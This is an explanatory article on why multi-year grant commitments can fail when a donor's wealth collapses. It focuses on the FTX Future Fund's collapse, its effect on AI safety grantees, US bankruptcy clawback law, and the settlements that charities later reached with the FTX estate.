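# Grant commitments that survive the collapse of a donor's assets

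## How does a promised grant become money, and where can it fail?

A grant commitment is a donor's promise to pay an organization, the grantee, for future work. The grantee may be a charity, a university or a research group. Many large grants run for two or three years, and donors commonly pay them in yearly installments. Few grantees can wait for the last installment before they begin, so they hire staff and sign leases with money the donor has not yet paid in mind. If the donor's fortune collapses before the remaining installments arrive, the grantee still owes the salaries and rent.

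Universities, civil rights groups and medical researchers have all lost promised grants when a donor's assets collapsed. Organizations that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, lost promised grants when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022. Grantees in that field now face the question of whether grants promised by donors whose wealth is stock in AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would survive a similar collapse.

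### From pledge to spending

A grant often begins as a pledge, a statement that a donor will give. The donor still owns all the money, and the pledge may not be binding. In Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), for example, the company committed 5% of its shares to a new giving body, subject to a stockholder vote.

Whether a grantee can collect a pledge from an individual donor in the United States depends heavily on how it was documented. Experts quoted in The Duke Chronicle's *Duke files claim of $10 million against estate of deceased alum* (2016) described pledges ranging from written contracts, the firmest kind, to vague conversations. Even a written pledge can lead to a legal fight if the donor dies, unless it also binds the donor's "heirs, successors and assigns". Grantees still plan around pledges, and some start spending before the money arrives.

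The next step is the grant agreement, which gives the grantee a right to receive the money if certain conditions are met. Until then, the money still belongs to the funder. The grantee's right can be weaker than it looks. Under the Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms & Conditions*, each payment depends on the foundation's approval of the grantee's milestones and reports, and the foundation may change payment dates or amounts in its "reasonable discretion". It may also stop paying if it is not reasonably satisfied with progress, or if the grantee's leadership changes significantly. The listed grounds for termination all concern the grantee, not the foundation's own finances, but the discretion over dates and amounts isn't limited to reasons concerning the grantee. A sample multi-year agreement (2024) from the Dana Foundation, which funds brain science, sets out payments by year and gives the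 foundation a similar power to defer or change them.

Most grantees start hiring at this stage, and US accounting rules can make them look richer than they are. According to ASAE's *How New Guidance Affects Accounting for Contributions and Grants*, a promise is conditional when the grantee must overcome some barrier and the donor can otherwise take back the assets or withdraw the promise. A grantee books a conditional promise as revenue only when it meets the conditions, but books an unconditional one immediately, as the flowchart in KPMG's *FASB clarifies how NFPs and others account for grants* shows. A charity's accounts can therefore show a healthy surplus that is mostly money one donor has promised but not yet paid.

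Some grantees also start work after a funder has decided to make a grant but before the award is binding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Its staff approve a grant conditionally and then recommend it to a separate body, which does the legal checks and pays. Until that body has finished, nobody can legally guarantee the grant, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through, and most of the exceptions came at the grantee's own request. But the main donors stayed solvent in those years, so this record is little evidence of what would happen if they did not. The wait is also short. In 2024 the median time to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits other than universities, 50 for US universities and 76 for universities abroad. The later parts of an instalment grant,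 which a funder awards for several years and pays in parts, are at risk for far longer.

Once a grant is paid, the money belongs to the grantee, but the grantee may still have to return it. If the grant is for a particular project, the grantee must normally return what it has not used by the end date. In Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, money counts as used once the grantee has formally agreed to spend it, so a signed contract or purchase order is enough. If a condition remains unmet, the grantee holds the cash but records a liability of the same size. If the donor goes bankrupt, those who manage its remaining assets for the creditors can sometimes recover money it has already paid out, even if the grant agreement doesn't mention this. Lawyers call this clawback.

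Finally, the grantee spends, and the money belongs to employees, landlords and suppliers. Most private funders pay the grantee before this point, but some governments pay afterwards. Under the standard agreement that DSIT, the United Kingdom's science and technology department, uses for its AI alignment grants, the recipient must first pay for the work in full and then submit a claim early in the following month. The department pays within 30 days of approving the claim, so a salary paid at the start of a month may take more than two months to be reimbursed. The British state is unlikely to collapse as FTX did, but the grantee is in effect lending it money until the claim is paid.

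### Who owns the money before it arrives

Intermediaries often stand between the donor and the grantee. There are at least four kinds, and they differ in how fully the donor has parted with the money.

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. It owns what the donor has given it, although the donor may sit on its board and effectively run it. Some foundations own far more than others, as two examples in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Feeling the Loss* (2009) show. The Picower Foundation had an endowment and listed assets of $950 million in 2007. The JEHT Foundation, which supported criminal justice reform and human rights, gave away $20 million to $30 million a year but had no endowment. Its founder, Jeanne Levy-Church, and her husband funded it with a gift each year, so the later payments of a three-year JEHT grant depended on the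 couple's next two gifts.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which the law calls the sponsoring organization. According to the IRS, once the donor has paid in, that organization has legal control and the donor keeps only the privilege of advising on investments and grants. The statute, as quoted in the Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds*, requires the sponsoring organization to own and control the account.

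Some donors give through a company they own, typically a limited liability company (LLC). Anthropic chose a wholly-owned LLC for its new fund rather than a 501(c)(3), the usual form of US charity, because an LLC can switch more easily between kinds of giving. The LLC owns the assets, but the donor owns the LLC, so the assets' value remains part of the donor's wealth. Assets given to a foundation or a donor-advised fund are no longer part of that wealth.

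The last kind of body is a grantmaking team with no assets of its own. Most of its grantees probably think of the team as the funder, since its staff talk to them, review their budgets and approve their grants, but someone else has to pay. The staff of FTX's Future Fund, for example, approved grants that only FTX's founders could pay for. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, most Coefficient staff work at two entities that make no grants. A public charity, several donor-advised funds, a social welfare organization and the Good Ventures Foundation pay the grants. How safe a Coefficient grant is therefore depends partly on how much its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have already moved into paying entities like these. In a November 2022 message reproduced in *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, Moskovitz estimated that about $3 billion was in foundations, in addition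 to what Bloomberg counted as his personal wealth.

### Three ways a donor can fail

In the mildest failure, the donor's assets lose value and the donor stays solvent but gives less. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, reported that the assets available to Coefficient had dropped by about 40% in half a year as the stock market fell. Coefficient had tentatively planned to give $500 million that year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective aid programmes. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, the charities got $350 million, more than the $300 million of the year before.

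The cut reduced planned funding and left signed grants intact, which a solvent donor can typically do but an insolvent one can't. It still hurt people who had believed the plan. Alexander Berger wrote that he felt some responsibility for GiveWell's funding gap, because the tentative figure had led some other donors to hold back.

A fall in asset prices also affects some grantees more than others. Berger and Favaloro describe a funder that ranks possible grants by how much good each dollar does and funds them in that order until the money runs out. When the funder has less money, the cut-off rises. A programme that distributes bednets can use another $10 million at nearly the same value per dollar, so many of its possible grants are close to the cut-off and it loses a lot of funding when the cut-off rises. Most possible grants for malaria research are well above or well below the cut-off,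 so it loses less. Prices can also recover. Coefficient Giving later wrote that its available assets had fallen by half and then regained half of the loss, which would leave them a quarter below the peak.

Insolvency is worse for the grantee, because the donor's debts exceed the donor's assets and the grantee must compete with other creditors. Aubrey McClendon, an oil and gas magnate, died in a car crash in March 2016. *Duke University Is Making Claims Against Aubrey McClendon’s Estate* (Shen, 2016) reports that he had pledged $18.8 million to Duke since 2013 and that about $9.9 million of it was unpaid. McClendon had borrowed heavily against his assets to fund a comeback, and creditors' lawyers thought he owed more than he owned, though others disputed this. One claim against the estate exceeded $465 million. When he died, he was under indictment for conspiring to rig oil and gas prices,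 but not for stealing the money he gave away.

Duke had the documents to prove its pledges, and the estate did not contest them. Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) explained that the university filed its claim to keep its place among the secured creditors, who can seize particular assets, and the unsecured ones, who share what remains. An academic who spoke to The Duke Chronicle expected Duke to get some of the money but not all. The Duke Chronicle's *Duke withdraws claim against estate of deceased alum Aubrey McClendon* (2016) reported that the university dropped the claim later that month because of the bad publicity. A charity can therefore leave a legally binding pledge uncollected to protect its reputation.

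Corporate pledges can fail in this way too. Silicon Valley Bank had promised a community plan of about $11 billion, mostly loans and investments rather than grants. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, the federal agency that took it over declared that the pledges "ended with the failure of the bank", as quoted in San Jose Inside's *FDIC Says Agreement By SVB To Invest $11B in Communities Died*. By then the bank had spent $3.1 billion of the plan, according to Banker & Tradesman's *First Citizens Pledges $6.5B to MA, CA Community Investments*. The bank's buyer later made a smaller pledge of its own, which nobody could have planned on.

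The third possibility is that the donor's money turns out to be stolen, or never to have existed. Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' deposits, until his arrest in December 2008. JEHT's donors had their money with him. Within days of the arrest, the foundation announced that it had stopped all grantmaking "effective immediately", in a statement printed in HuffPost's *The Bernie Madoff victims keep piling up*. Picower also closed. Its endowment should have made it a much safer funder than JEHT, but that money was with Madoff too.

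How much each grantee lost depended on how much of its grant JEHT had paid by that week. The Equal Justice Initiative (EJI), a legal charity in Alabama, never received the first payment of a three-year, $1.5 million grant. JEHT had been providing nearly a quarter of its annual budget, according to EJI (2009). Human Rights First had just secured $800,000 a year for three years from JEHT. It was already making cuts because of the recession, and it laid off 11 of its 68 staff, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Brown University had received all of its JEHT grant for addiction research before the collapse, and a spokesman said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Ponzi scheme wipes out foundation that gave to U* (2009) that the work would be completed.

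Theft also differs from ordinary insolvency in that its victims may want back what the thief gave away, even from charities that accepted it in good faith.

Any of these failures can also lead a grantee's other funders to suspend their payments. Under the MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Agreement Provisions*, a grantee must promptly report any notice that another significant funder is ending its support. A funder with terms like the Gates Foundation's could then suspend its payments if it reasonably believed that the loss threatened the project.

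### Four protections and an example

Donors and grantees have four main ways to guard against these failures. The donor can make an advance payment, which covers the whole of a multi-year grant at the start. The donor can also make an irrevocable transfer, giving assets it has no right to take back to an independent entity, whose decisions it does not control and which then makes the grants. A third option is to set money aside for a particular promise, either in escrow, where a third party holds the money and releases it on stated conditions, or through a fully funded commitment, where the donor makes the promise only after setting aside enough cash or safe assets to cover all of it. Finally, the grantee can keep an operating reserve, which is unrestricted money to cover its costs if income stops.

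Suppose a donor awards a grantee $3 million over three years. The grantee spends $1 million a year, or about $83,000 a month, and has no other income or reserves. Under an instalment grant, the donor pays $1 million at the start of each year. Under an advance payment, it pays all $3 million on the first day. At the end of month 10, the donor's assets collapse. The grantee has a team on contracts and a lease that runs into the second year, and it does not yet know whether the donor has only become poorer, gone bankrupt or committed theft.

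## What happened to grantees when FTX failed?

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. He promised to give away his whole fortune, which one estimate put above $22 billion. But he and a few colleagues were taking customers' deposits and spending them through Alameda on investments, houses, political donations and gifts to charity. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

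### From launch to bankruptcy

Most of FTX's grants for AI safety came from the Future Fund, which launched on 28 February 2022. Its staff planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle give up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, *Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). They took applications for three weeks and received more than 1,700.

The FTX Future Fund made grants quickly. It gave more than 100 outside "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and its staff typically reviewed their recommendations within 72 hours. The fund reported that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the total had reached $160 million by 1 September.

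The $160 million is the amount awarded, not the amount paid, and it probably includes some grants that the recipients turned down. The fund's website listed $7.5 million for Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, but the organization's trustees had rejected the offer after checking the donor. MITRE, an American research organization, declined $485,000 and asked the fund to remove the grant from its website, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. Neither organization would tell Bloomberg why it had refused the money.

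In November a news report about the ties between FTX and Alameda led customers to withdraw their money, much of which FTX no longer had. The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). In their letter, they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The fund had launched publicly less than nine months earlier, so almost all its payments were recent enough for grantees to worry about clawback.

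### Who paid the grants

The Future Fund was part of FTX Foundation, a nonprofit corporation later renamed FTX Philanthropy. The foundation was legally separate from the exchange and was not one of the entities that filed for bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried was its only member, and he and his closest colleagues sat on its board, though a grantee could reasonably have thought it had a promise from an independent charity.

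A lawsuit against Goodly Labs, a nonprofit focused on AI, suggests that the foundation's separate status meant little. The FTX Recovery Trust, which now pursues claims for FTX's creditors, wants back the $500,000 Goodly received in March 2022 and the $185,000 it received that October. The trust alleges that the money for each payment left the FTX companies, passed through the foundation and reached Goodly on the same day, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, issued in February 2026. Bankman-Fried had publicly promised the foundation at least 1% of FTX's fees, but the trust alleges that most of the foundation's money came from Alameda, which had mixed its own funds with customers' deposits.

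A judge has to assume at that stage of a case that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order doesn't prove them, but other evidence supports them. The FTX Examiner (2024), an independent investigator appointed by the bankruptcy court, cited a finding by FTX's new management that the foundation's grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customer and company money. Some payments may have bypassed the foundation. 1Day Sooner, a pandemic preparedness nonprofit, told Bloomberg that its first grant arrived by wire from North Dimension Inc., one of the bankrupt FTX companies.

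The court order and the examiner's report contain no sign that the foundation had an endowment, or that anyone had set aside cash for grants it had already promised. The Future Fund announced a spending target at its launch but disclosed no endowment, as Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) noted. It probably had little money beyond what Bankman-Fried and his colleagues sent when a payment was due. Grantees were therefore in much the same position as those of the JEHT Foundation, whose donors gave it money each year, except that JEHT's donors had believed the money they gave was their own.

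The fund doesn't seem to have published a payment schedule, and the known cases differ. 1Day Sooner received all of a $350,000 grant in August 2022. Goodly received two payments seven months apart, but it is unclear whether they belonged to one grant or two. A Cambridge student with a grant for a four-year PhD had received nothing a month after he started. The clearest evidence of yearly instalments comes from a different funder, the Bankman-Fried family foundation Building a Stronger Future, which had paid the news organization ProPublica only the first part of a $5 million grant.

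These arrangements limit what the usual protections could have done. A separate foundation protects its grantees if it already owns the money when the donor fails, but the foundation apparently held the money for Goodly's grant for less than a day. Faster payment would have gotten cash to grantees, but much of it would have been other people's deposits.

### Promised but unpaid

A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that about $90 million the Future Fund had promised would never be paid. That would be more than half of the $160 million in awards the fund had reported by September. The share may be lower, because the $160 million excludes anything the fund awarded in its last ten weeks. Nobody has published how many grantees were waiting for money, or how much of the $90 million was for later installments of grants that had already begun.

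The dollar total is also a poor guide to how many people were affected. In the FTX Future Fund's June figures, 41 grants and investments of at least $500,000 made up $109 million of the $132 million, while 119 grants of less than $50,000 totaled $2 million. The loss of a few large grants could therefore account for most of the $90 million, and many of the people who lost their income may have been waiting for grants too small to change that figure much.

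Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge student, began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science in October 2022 with a promised grant of $158,000 for his fees and living costs. The money hadn't come by November, but he expected it before his first end-of-term bill. Reuters reported that his college gave him until 31 January to find another funder. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February.

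Grantees like him probably had little to gain from legal action. Duke University could file a claim against Aubrey McClendon's estate, but a Future Fund grantee whose agreement was with the foundation had a claim on a body that was outside the bankruptcy and apparently had little money. A grantee with a claim on an FTX company would have been competing with the customers whose deposits had paid for the other grants. Grantees had a better chance of finding a new funder, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) soon invited those affected to apply for emergency support.

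### Paid but unspent

Grantees that still had FTX money in the bank had to decide whether to spend it. If they spent it on the project, they might later have to repay money they no longer had. Returning it would probably stop the project, and the estate might never have asked for the money.

Many grantees held off on spending their FTX money. 1Day Sooner told Bloomberg in the first weeks after the collapse that it had not spent its $350,000 and had no immediate plans to. Effective Ventures, the British charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, set aside £3.3 million of donations from FTX and sought clearance from the National Crime Agency under money-laundering law, according to CryptoNewz's *FTX-Funded Charity Effective Ventures Acted 'Diligently' Protecting Funds*. It later agreed in a settlement to repay what it had received from FTX in 2022.

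In February 2023, FTX's new management asked recipients to return their money by the end of the month and warned that it could sue those who refused. The University of Toronto decided to return the full $492,119 it had received for a project that collects academics' forecasts of the effects of social programmes. Reevely (2023), in *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*, reported that two other Canadian universities, Western University and the University of Ottawa, didn't say what they would do. Western's grant was for research on resilient food sources. An Ottawa researcher had been due $250,000 for work on germ-killing plastics, but the university wouldn't confirm whether the money had arrived.

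Reuters counted more than $13 million in grants that the fund had announced for university projects, and at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each. A university can usually cover a repayment of that size from its general funds, but an individual researcher often can't afford one. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Reuters that about a dozen recipients of grants between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, and that many people were going to "sit tight".

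*The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (Molly, 2025) explains that the US deadline for the estate to sue passed in November 2024. A grantee that wanted to be sure it could keep the money before spending it would have had to leave it idle for two years, by which time the project it was meant for might have been over. Until then, the grantee's bank balance overstated its runway, the number of months it could operate on money it was free to use. No one has published a total for the money that grantees froze in this way.

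### Paid and spent

1Day Sooner had also received $25,000 in May, and had spent it by the time FTX collapsed. A grantee that had already spent its money had done the work and didn't have to stop anything immediately. But if the estate demanded repayment, the money would have to come from reserves, another donor's grant or, for an individual, personal savings.

Small recipients couldn't count on the estate ignoring them. Its lawyers decided that the smallest gifts would cost more to recover than they were worth, according to the FTX Examiner, but didn't publicly state a cutoff. A member of Open Philanthropy's legal team wrote in *FTX Examiner Report* that many grantees with less than $50,000 had received clawback letters. One student who spoke to Reuters thought that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. The student was guessing from the size of online groups,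 but there seems to be no better estimate.

The closest thing to a count of paid grants is a list FTX's lawyers gave the FTX Examiner of over 1,200 donations by the whole group of companies, not just the Future Fund. The lawyers contacted more than 300 nonprofits that had together received over $200 million, and by March 2024 they had collected about $70 million without suing anyone. These figures don't separate money that nonprofits had spent from money they still held. Subtracting the Future Fund's $90 million in unpaid promises from its $160 million in awards suggests that it paid very roughly $70 million, but the two figures may not cover the same grants.

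### How much was for AI safety

As of June 2022, AI accounted for about $20 million (15%) of the Future Fund's $132 million in grants and investments, and for 76 of the 262 awards. Those 76 averaged about $260,000, roughly half the fund's overall average. Regrantors had recommended 60 of them, according to the FTX Future Fund, and those 60 averaged under $200,000. Many of the AI grantees were therefore likely to be individuals or small groups, with less to fall back on than a university.

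By the time of the collapse, the Future Fund had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 summary of New York Times reporting. This included $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems safe.

The same article gives a much larger total, more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organizations, but $500 million of that was FTX's investment in Anthropic. The bankruptcy estate could sell the shares FTX received for that investment, but it could recover a grant only by getting the money back from the grantee. Counting the investment as a grant would make FTX's support for AI safety look nearly 18 times as large as it was.

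Nobody has published how much of the $30 million had reached grantees by November. If the unpaid share of AI safety grants was the same as for the fund's awards overall, about $17 million was unpaid. The real figure could well be lower, since the fund may have paid small grants in a lump sum more often than large ones.

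## When can a grant that has been paid be taken back?

In the United States, clawback can undo a gift that the donor completed months or years before going bankrupt, even if the grantee knew nothing of the donor's troubles. Without this power, a debtor about to fail could give everything away and leave the creditors with nothing. The American rule descends from an English statute of 1570.

Its main modern form is section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, which covers payments the debtor made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. This lookback period was one year until 2005. The estate can reverse a payment made in that period if the debtor was trying to cheat creditors, or if the debtor was insolvent and got too little in return.

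### Fraud and insolvency

For a claim of deliberate fraud, the estate must show that the debtor paid with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" someone it owed money. It must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard for a civil case, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*. Only the debtor's intent counts, so a grantee's honesty doesn't defeat the claim by itself. A charitable gift may not meet this test, since a thief may give money away simply to do good. The estate may reply that the gifts made the donor look trustworthy and kept new deposits coming in.

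The other claim, which lawyers call constructive fraud, requires no dishonesty. The estate must show that the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for the payment and was in a bad financial state, which usually means it was insolvent on the day it paid or became insolvent by paying. It's also enough if the debtor kept too little capital to run its business, or expected to run up debts it couldn't pay. To prove insolvency, the estate only has to show that the debtor was more likely than not insolvent.

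FTX's estate had good reason to think it could show insolvency. White's *Not just one bad apple* quotes the estate's argument, in a suit against rival exchange Binance, that the FTX companies "certainly were balance-sheet insolvent by early 2021". If that is right, they were already insolvent a year before the Future Fund launched, and every payment they made for its grants is open to challenge.

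### Why an honest charity has a weak defense

A recipient that took a payment in good faith may keep it to the extent that it gave the debtor something of value. Most charities can show good faith, but few can show value, which the statute defines as property or the paying or securing of a debt. A company that sold FTX $100,000 worth of computers gave it property that could be sold to repay creditors. A nonprofit that spent $100,000 of FTX's money on pandemic research did not, even if the research did the public a lot of good.

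The grantee might argue that the donor wanted the research done and got what it paid for. That argument is stronger if the grant agreement required the grantee to deliver something to the donor, but the grant then looks more like a purchase. The *FTX Examiners Initial Report* (2024) describes a "donation" of this kind. In October 2021 FTX's American exchange gave $1 million to a cryptocurrency trade association so that the association would be at the exchange's "full disposal" for contacts, scheduling and reviewing drafts. If it acted in good faith, an organization that sells its help like this could have a better claim that it gave value than a charity that kept its independence.

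A binding pledge may help a little. Paying an existing debt counts as value, so a grantee could argue that the donor paid what it owed. But the estate can cancel obligations from the lookback period as well as payments, so a pledge signed a year before bankruptcy probably adds little protection. An older pledge may add more, although a separate rule on "preferences" lets an estate recover many payments of existing debts from the last 90 days before bankruptcy.

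### Money that passes through several hands

Once the estate has reversed a payment, section 550 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code allows it to collect from the first recipient or any later one. Lowenthal (2020) explains in *New Appeals Court Ruling on the Scope of Subsequent Transferee Liability* that if the recipient of a fraudulent transfer passes the cash to a third party, that party can be liable too.

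Later recipients have a defense if they gave value in good faith and didn't know the payment could be undone. A grantee's employees and landlord can therefore normally keep their wages and rent, because they provided work and office space. An organization that received part of the money as a further grant is in a weaker position. It might argue that it gave the intermediary value, for example by doing work the intermediary had promised to arrange, but a court might treat the payment as just a second gift.

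The estate can't collect the same money twice. If the first recipient repays everything, the organizations it funded are safe.

Many Future Fund grantees could describe themselves as later recipients, since their money came through the FTX Foundation. But courts sometimes disregard an intermediary that only passed money along and treat the next organization as the first recipient. The estate alleges that Goodly Labs' grant money entered and left the foundation on the same day, which, if true, would support treating Goodly as the first recipient.

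### How far back the estate can reach, and how long it has to sue

The estate can sometimes recover payments made before the two-year lookback period. Section 544(b) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code lets the estate use the rights that an unsecured creditor would have had under other law, usually state law. Germain points out in *Enhancing the Estate* that the state period can be longer than the federal one. It is commonly four years.

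The lookback period determines which payments are at risk, and a separate deadline in section 546(a) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code limits how long the estate has to sue. The estate normally has two years from the formal start of the case, which is the filing date in a voluntary bankruptcy. If a trustee is appointed during those two years, the estate has at least a year from the appointment. The time to sue ends early if the case closes.

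Suppose the donor in the earlier example pays its first $1 million on day one, collapses at the end of month 10 and files for bankruptcy at once. The payment is well inside the lookback period, and the estate can sue until the end of month 34, when the three-year project would be nearly over.

For FTX's estate, the two years ended in November 2024. Demand letters and negotiations don't extend the deadline, but a grantee can extend it by signing a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit while the two sides talk. Grantees outside the United States may also face claims under their own country's law, which can set a later deadline.

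### The exception for charitable gifts

In the past, churches frequently lost money under these rules. When a member who gave regularly went bankrupt, the church would face a demand to return donations it had often already spent, according to Church Law & Tax's *Can Bankruptcy Courts Recover Charitable Contributions?*. Congress responded with the *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998*.

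The Act protects a gift from a claim of constructive fraud if it is no more than 15% of the donor's gross annual income. It also protects a larger gift if the donor had a practice of giving that much. The protection also covers claims under state law. Once the bankruptcy begins, individual creditors can't bring those claims.

The exception has several limits:

- The donor must be a natural person, so gifts from companies don't qualify.
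- The gift must be cash or a financial instrument. A gift of land may still be recoverable, as the American Bankruptcy Institute notes. Shares count as financial instruments.
- The recipient must be a government body or the kind of charity to which Americans can make tax-deductible gifts. A student with a personal grant for a PhD doesn't qualify.
- The exception gives no protection if the donor intended to defraud creditors.

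It is also unclear whether the 15% limit applies to each gift or to the year's total because, as Reicher points out, the statute refers to a "contribution" in the singular. If it applies to each gift, a donor with an income of $10 million could give it all away in ten gifts of $1 million, each only 10% of that income. Litigation has continued under the Act. Fifteen years after Congress passed it, the Tenth Circuit (2013), a federal appeals court, had to apply the exception in a case against a church.

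Because the limit depends on income, it can be very low for someone whose wealth is mostly in shares. A founder with $1 billion in stock and an income of $500,000 could rely on the percentage rule only for gifts up to $75,000. A larger gift would have to be consistent with the founder's past giving.

Most FTX grantees had little hope of using the exception, since their money came from companies. There is a case for Congress to extend it to them. Congress protected churches because they may have spent the money before anyone asked for it back, and the same is true of these grantees. A small nonprofit also can't be expected to uncover a fraud that professionals missed. The *FTX Examiners Initial Report* says that one of FTX's auditors identified the separation of customer assets as a significant fraud risk, then failed to investigate many unusual transactions that would have exposed the problem.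 It also seems arbitrary for a grantee's protection to depend on whether a rich donor pays from a personal account or a company one.

The argument for creditors is that somebody has to bear the loss. SBLI, an institute for bankruptcy lawyers, says section 548 is meant to protect creditors against the depletion of the estate. FTX's customers had deposited money to trade and had never agreed to fund research. An exception for companies could also cost creditors far more than one for individuals, since a large company can give away hundreds of millions of dollars. Its owners could direct that money to groups they favored while the company was failing. A limit based on income would offer little protection if the company's reported income was false.

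The creditors' argument is strongest for money a grantee still holds. It is weaker for money the grantee has already spent in good faith, because the grantee may have to repay it with money from other donors, who had nothing to do with the fraud. Congress could limit protection to money spent before the bankruptcy, but that would reward grantees for spending quickly.

### What the FTX estate recovered

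FTX's lawyers began with the largest donations, then the next largest, and then worked with a second law firm on smaller ones. By early 2024 they had collected roughly $70 million, about a third of what the nonprofits they contacted had received. The money came from more than 50 nonprofits, or about one in six of those contacted.

They thought the smallest gifts weren't worth pursuing, which makes sense because a $50,000 grant pays for only 50 hours of work by a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. The grantee has to pay lawyers too, so even a weak claim can put pressure on it to settle. Some grantees, including the Alignment Research Center, gave money back for other reasons.

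#### Effective Ventures

The largest known charity settlement was with Effective Ventures. Its American organization paid the estate about $22.5 million and its British one about $4.2 million. The combined $26,786,503 equaled everything the two had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. If the estate's $70 million total includes these payments, as their timing suggests, Effective Ventures accounts for about 38% of it.

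The estate gave up its claims to about $2.7 million that the American organization had received in 2018 and 2019. Habryka, whose organization Lightcone Infrastructure the FTX estate also sued, posted about the settlement on an online forum, where a commenter suggested that Effective Ventures had no viable defense for keeping the 2022 money but a stronger case for keeping the 2018 money. The 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it was less clear that Alameda had been insolvent when it made them. This explanation fits the law, but neither side seems to have confirmed it.

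Most of the American organization's 2022 money was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented students. Effective Ventures said it had already secured the settlement money and none of its projects would have to contribute more. Apart from the FTX money itself, it would not use funds that donors had given for a specific project. Few grantees could find over $20 million without cutting their other work.

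Effective Ventures had also passed some of its FTX money to other organizations. According to the court papers, suing many of the smaller recipients would have cost more than it was worth, and they might have had additional defenses. Because Effective Ventures repaid the 2022 money in full, the estate had no reason to pursue those organizations for it.

#### GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund

GiveWell's case shows that a grant made through an intermediary can still be at risk of being taken back. FTX money went to the New Ventures Fund, which granted $1.5 million of it to GiveWell. GiveWell directed the $1.5 million to its recommended charities in May 2022. When FTX went bankrupt six months later, neither organization still had the money.

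The estate nevertheless proposed that each of them repay half of the $1.5 million, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell agreed. In May 2024, two years after it had sent the money on, it paid $625,000, which was half the grant less $125,000 for costs.

In return, the charities at the end of the chain didn't have to worry about clawback. GiveWell paid the settlement from its unrestricted funds. It would have had much more trouble making the same deal if donors had restricted all its money to particular programs.

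#### BERI and the lawsuits of 2024

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which helps university researchers who study threats to humanity's survival, also went through settlement proceedings over returning its FTX money. It published the outcome, which helped other grantees decide how to answer the estate's letters. Few could learn from earlier settlements, since the estate only had to file the larger ones publicly.

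As the deadline approached in November 2024, the estate filed over thirty lawsuits in a few days, White reports, several of them against nonprofits and political committees. Four of the political groups had received about $25 million in total, including $15.5 million that went to One Nation, a conservative advocacy group. Some of the money had reached these groups through Bankman-Fried or another executive, Ryan Salame, rather than directly from an FTX company. Even if a court treated those payments as personal gifts, the 1998 exception wouldn't cover them, because political advocacy groups aren't the kind of charity it requires.

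The estate sued over smaller sums as well as millions, as its case against Goodly Labs shows. The $70 million figure leaves out GiveWell's payment, any other settlements after early 2024 and any money recovered through the lawsuits. No later total for recoveries from nonprofits seems to be public.

### Does a charity that repays gain a claim on the estate?

In early 2024 FTX's lawyers told the court that they expected to repay customers and other creditors in full, based on what their holdings had been worth on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. This raised the question of why grantees should return money if the creditors would be paid anyway.

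The recovery of FTX's assets weakened the moral case for clawback more than the legal one. A court assesses the donor's solvency on the date of the gift, so a later rise in the value of its assets doesn't make it solvent in retrospect. The estate may also be able to recover more than creditors are still owed. The law firm Jones Day (2018) describes a bankruptcy court's ruling that section 550 doesn't limit recovery to that amount, unlike most state laws on fraudulent transfers.

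Some grantees hoped that if they returned a grant, they might become unsecured creditors for the same amount and eventually get the money back. Section 502(h) of the Bankruptcy Code gives this idea some support, because it treats a claim that arises from the estate's recovery of property as if it had existed before the bankruptcy. In *Memorandum of Decision*, Idaho bankruptcy judge Pappas states that such a recovery will usually lead to an allowed claim.

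Pappas still rejected the claim in that case. A woman had put her daughter's name on the title to her pickup truck so that the daughter could avoid probate. When the daughter went bankrupt, the estate took the truck and sold it for $8,000. The mother's claim failed because the daughter had never transferred anything to her that the estate could reverse.

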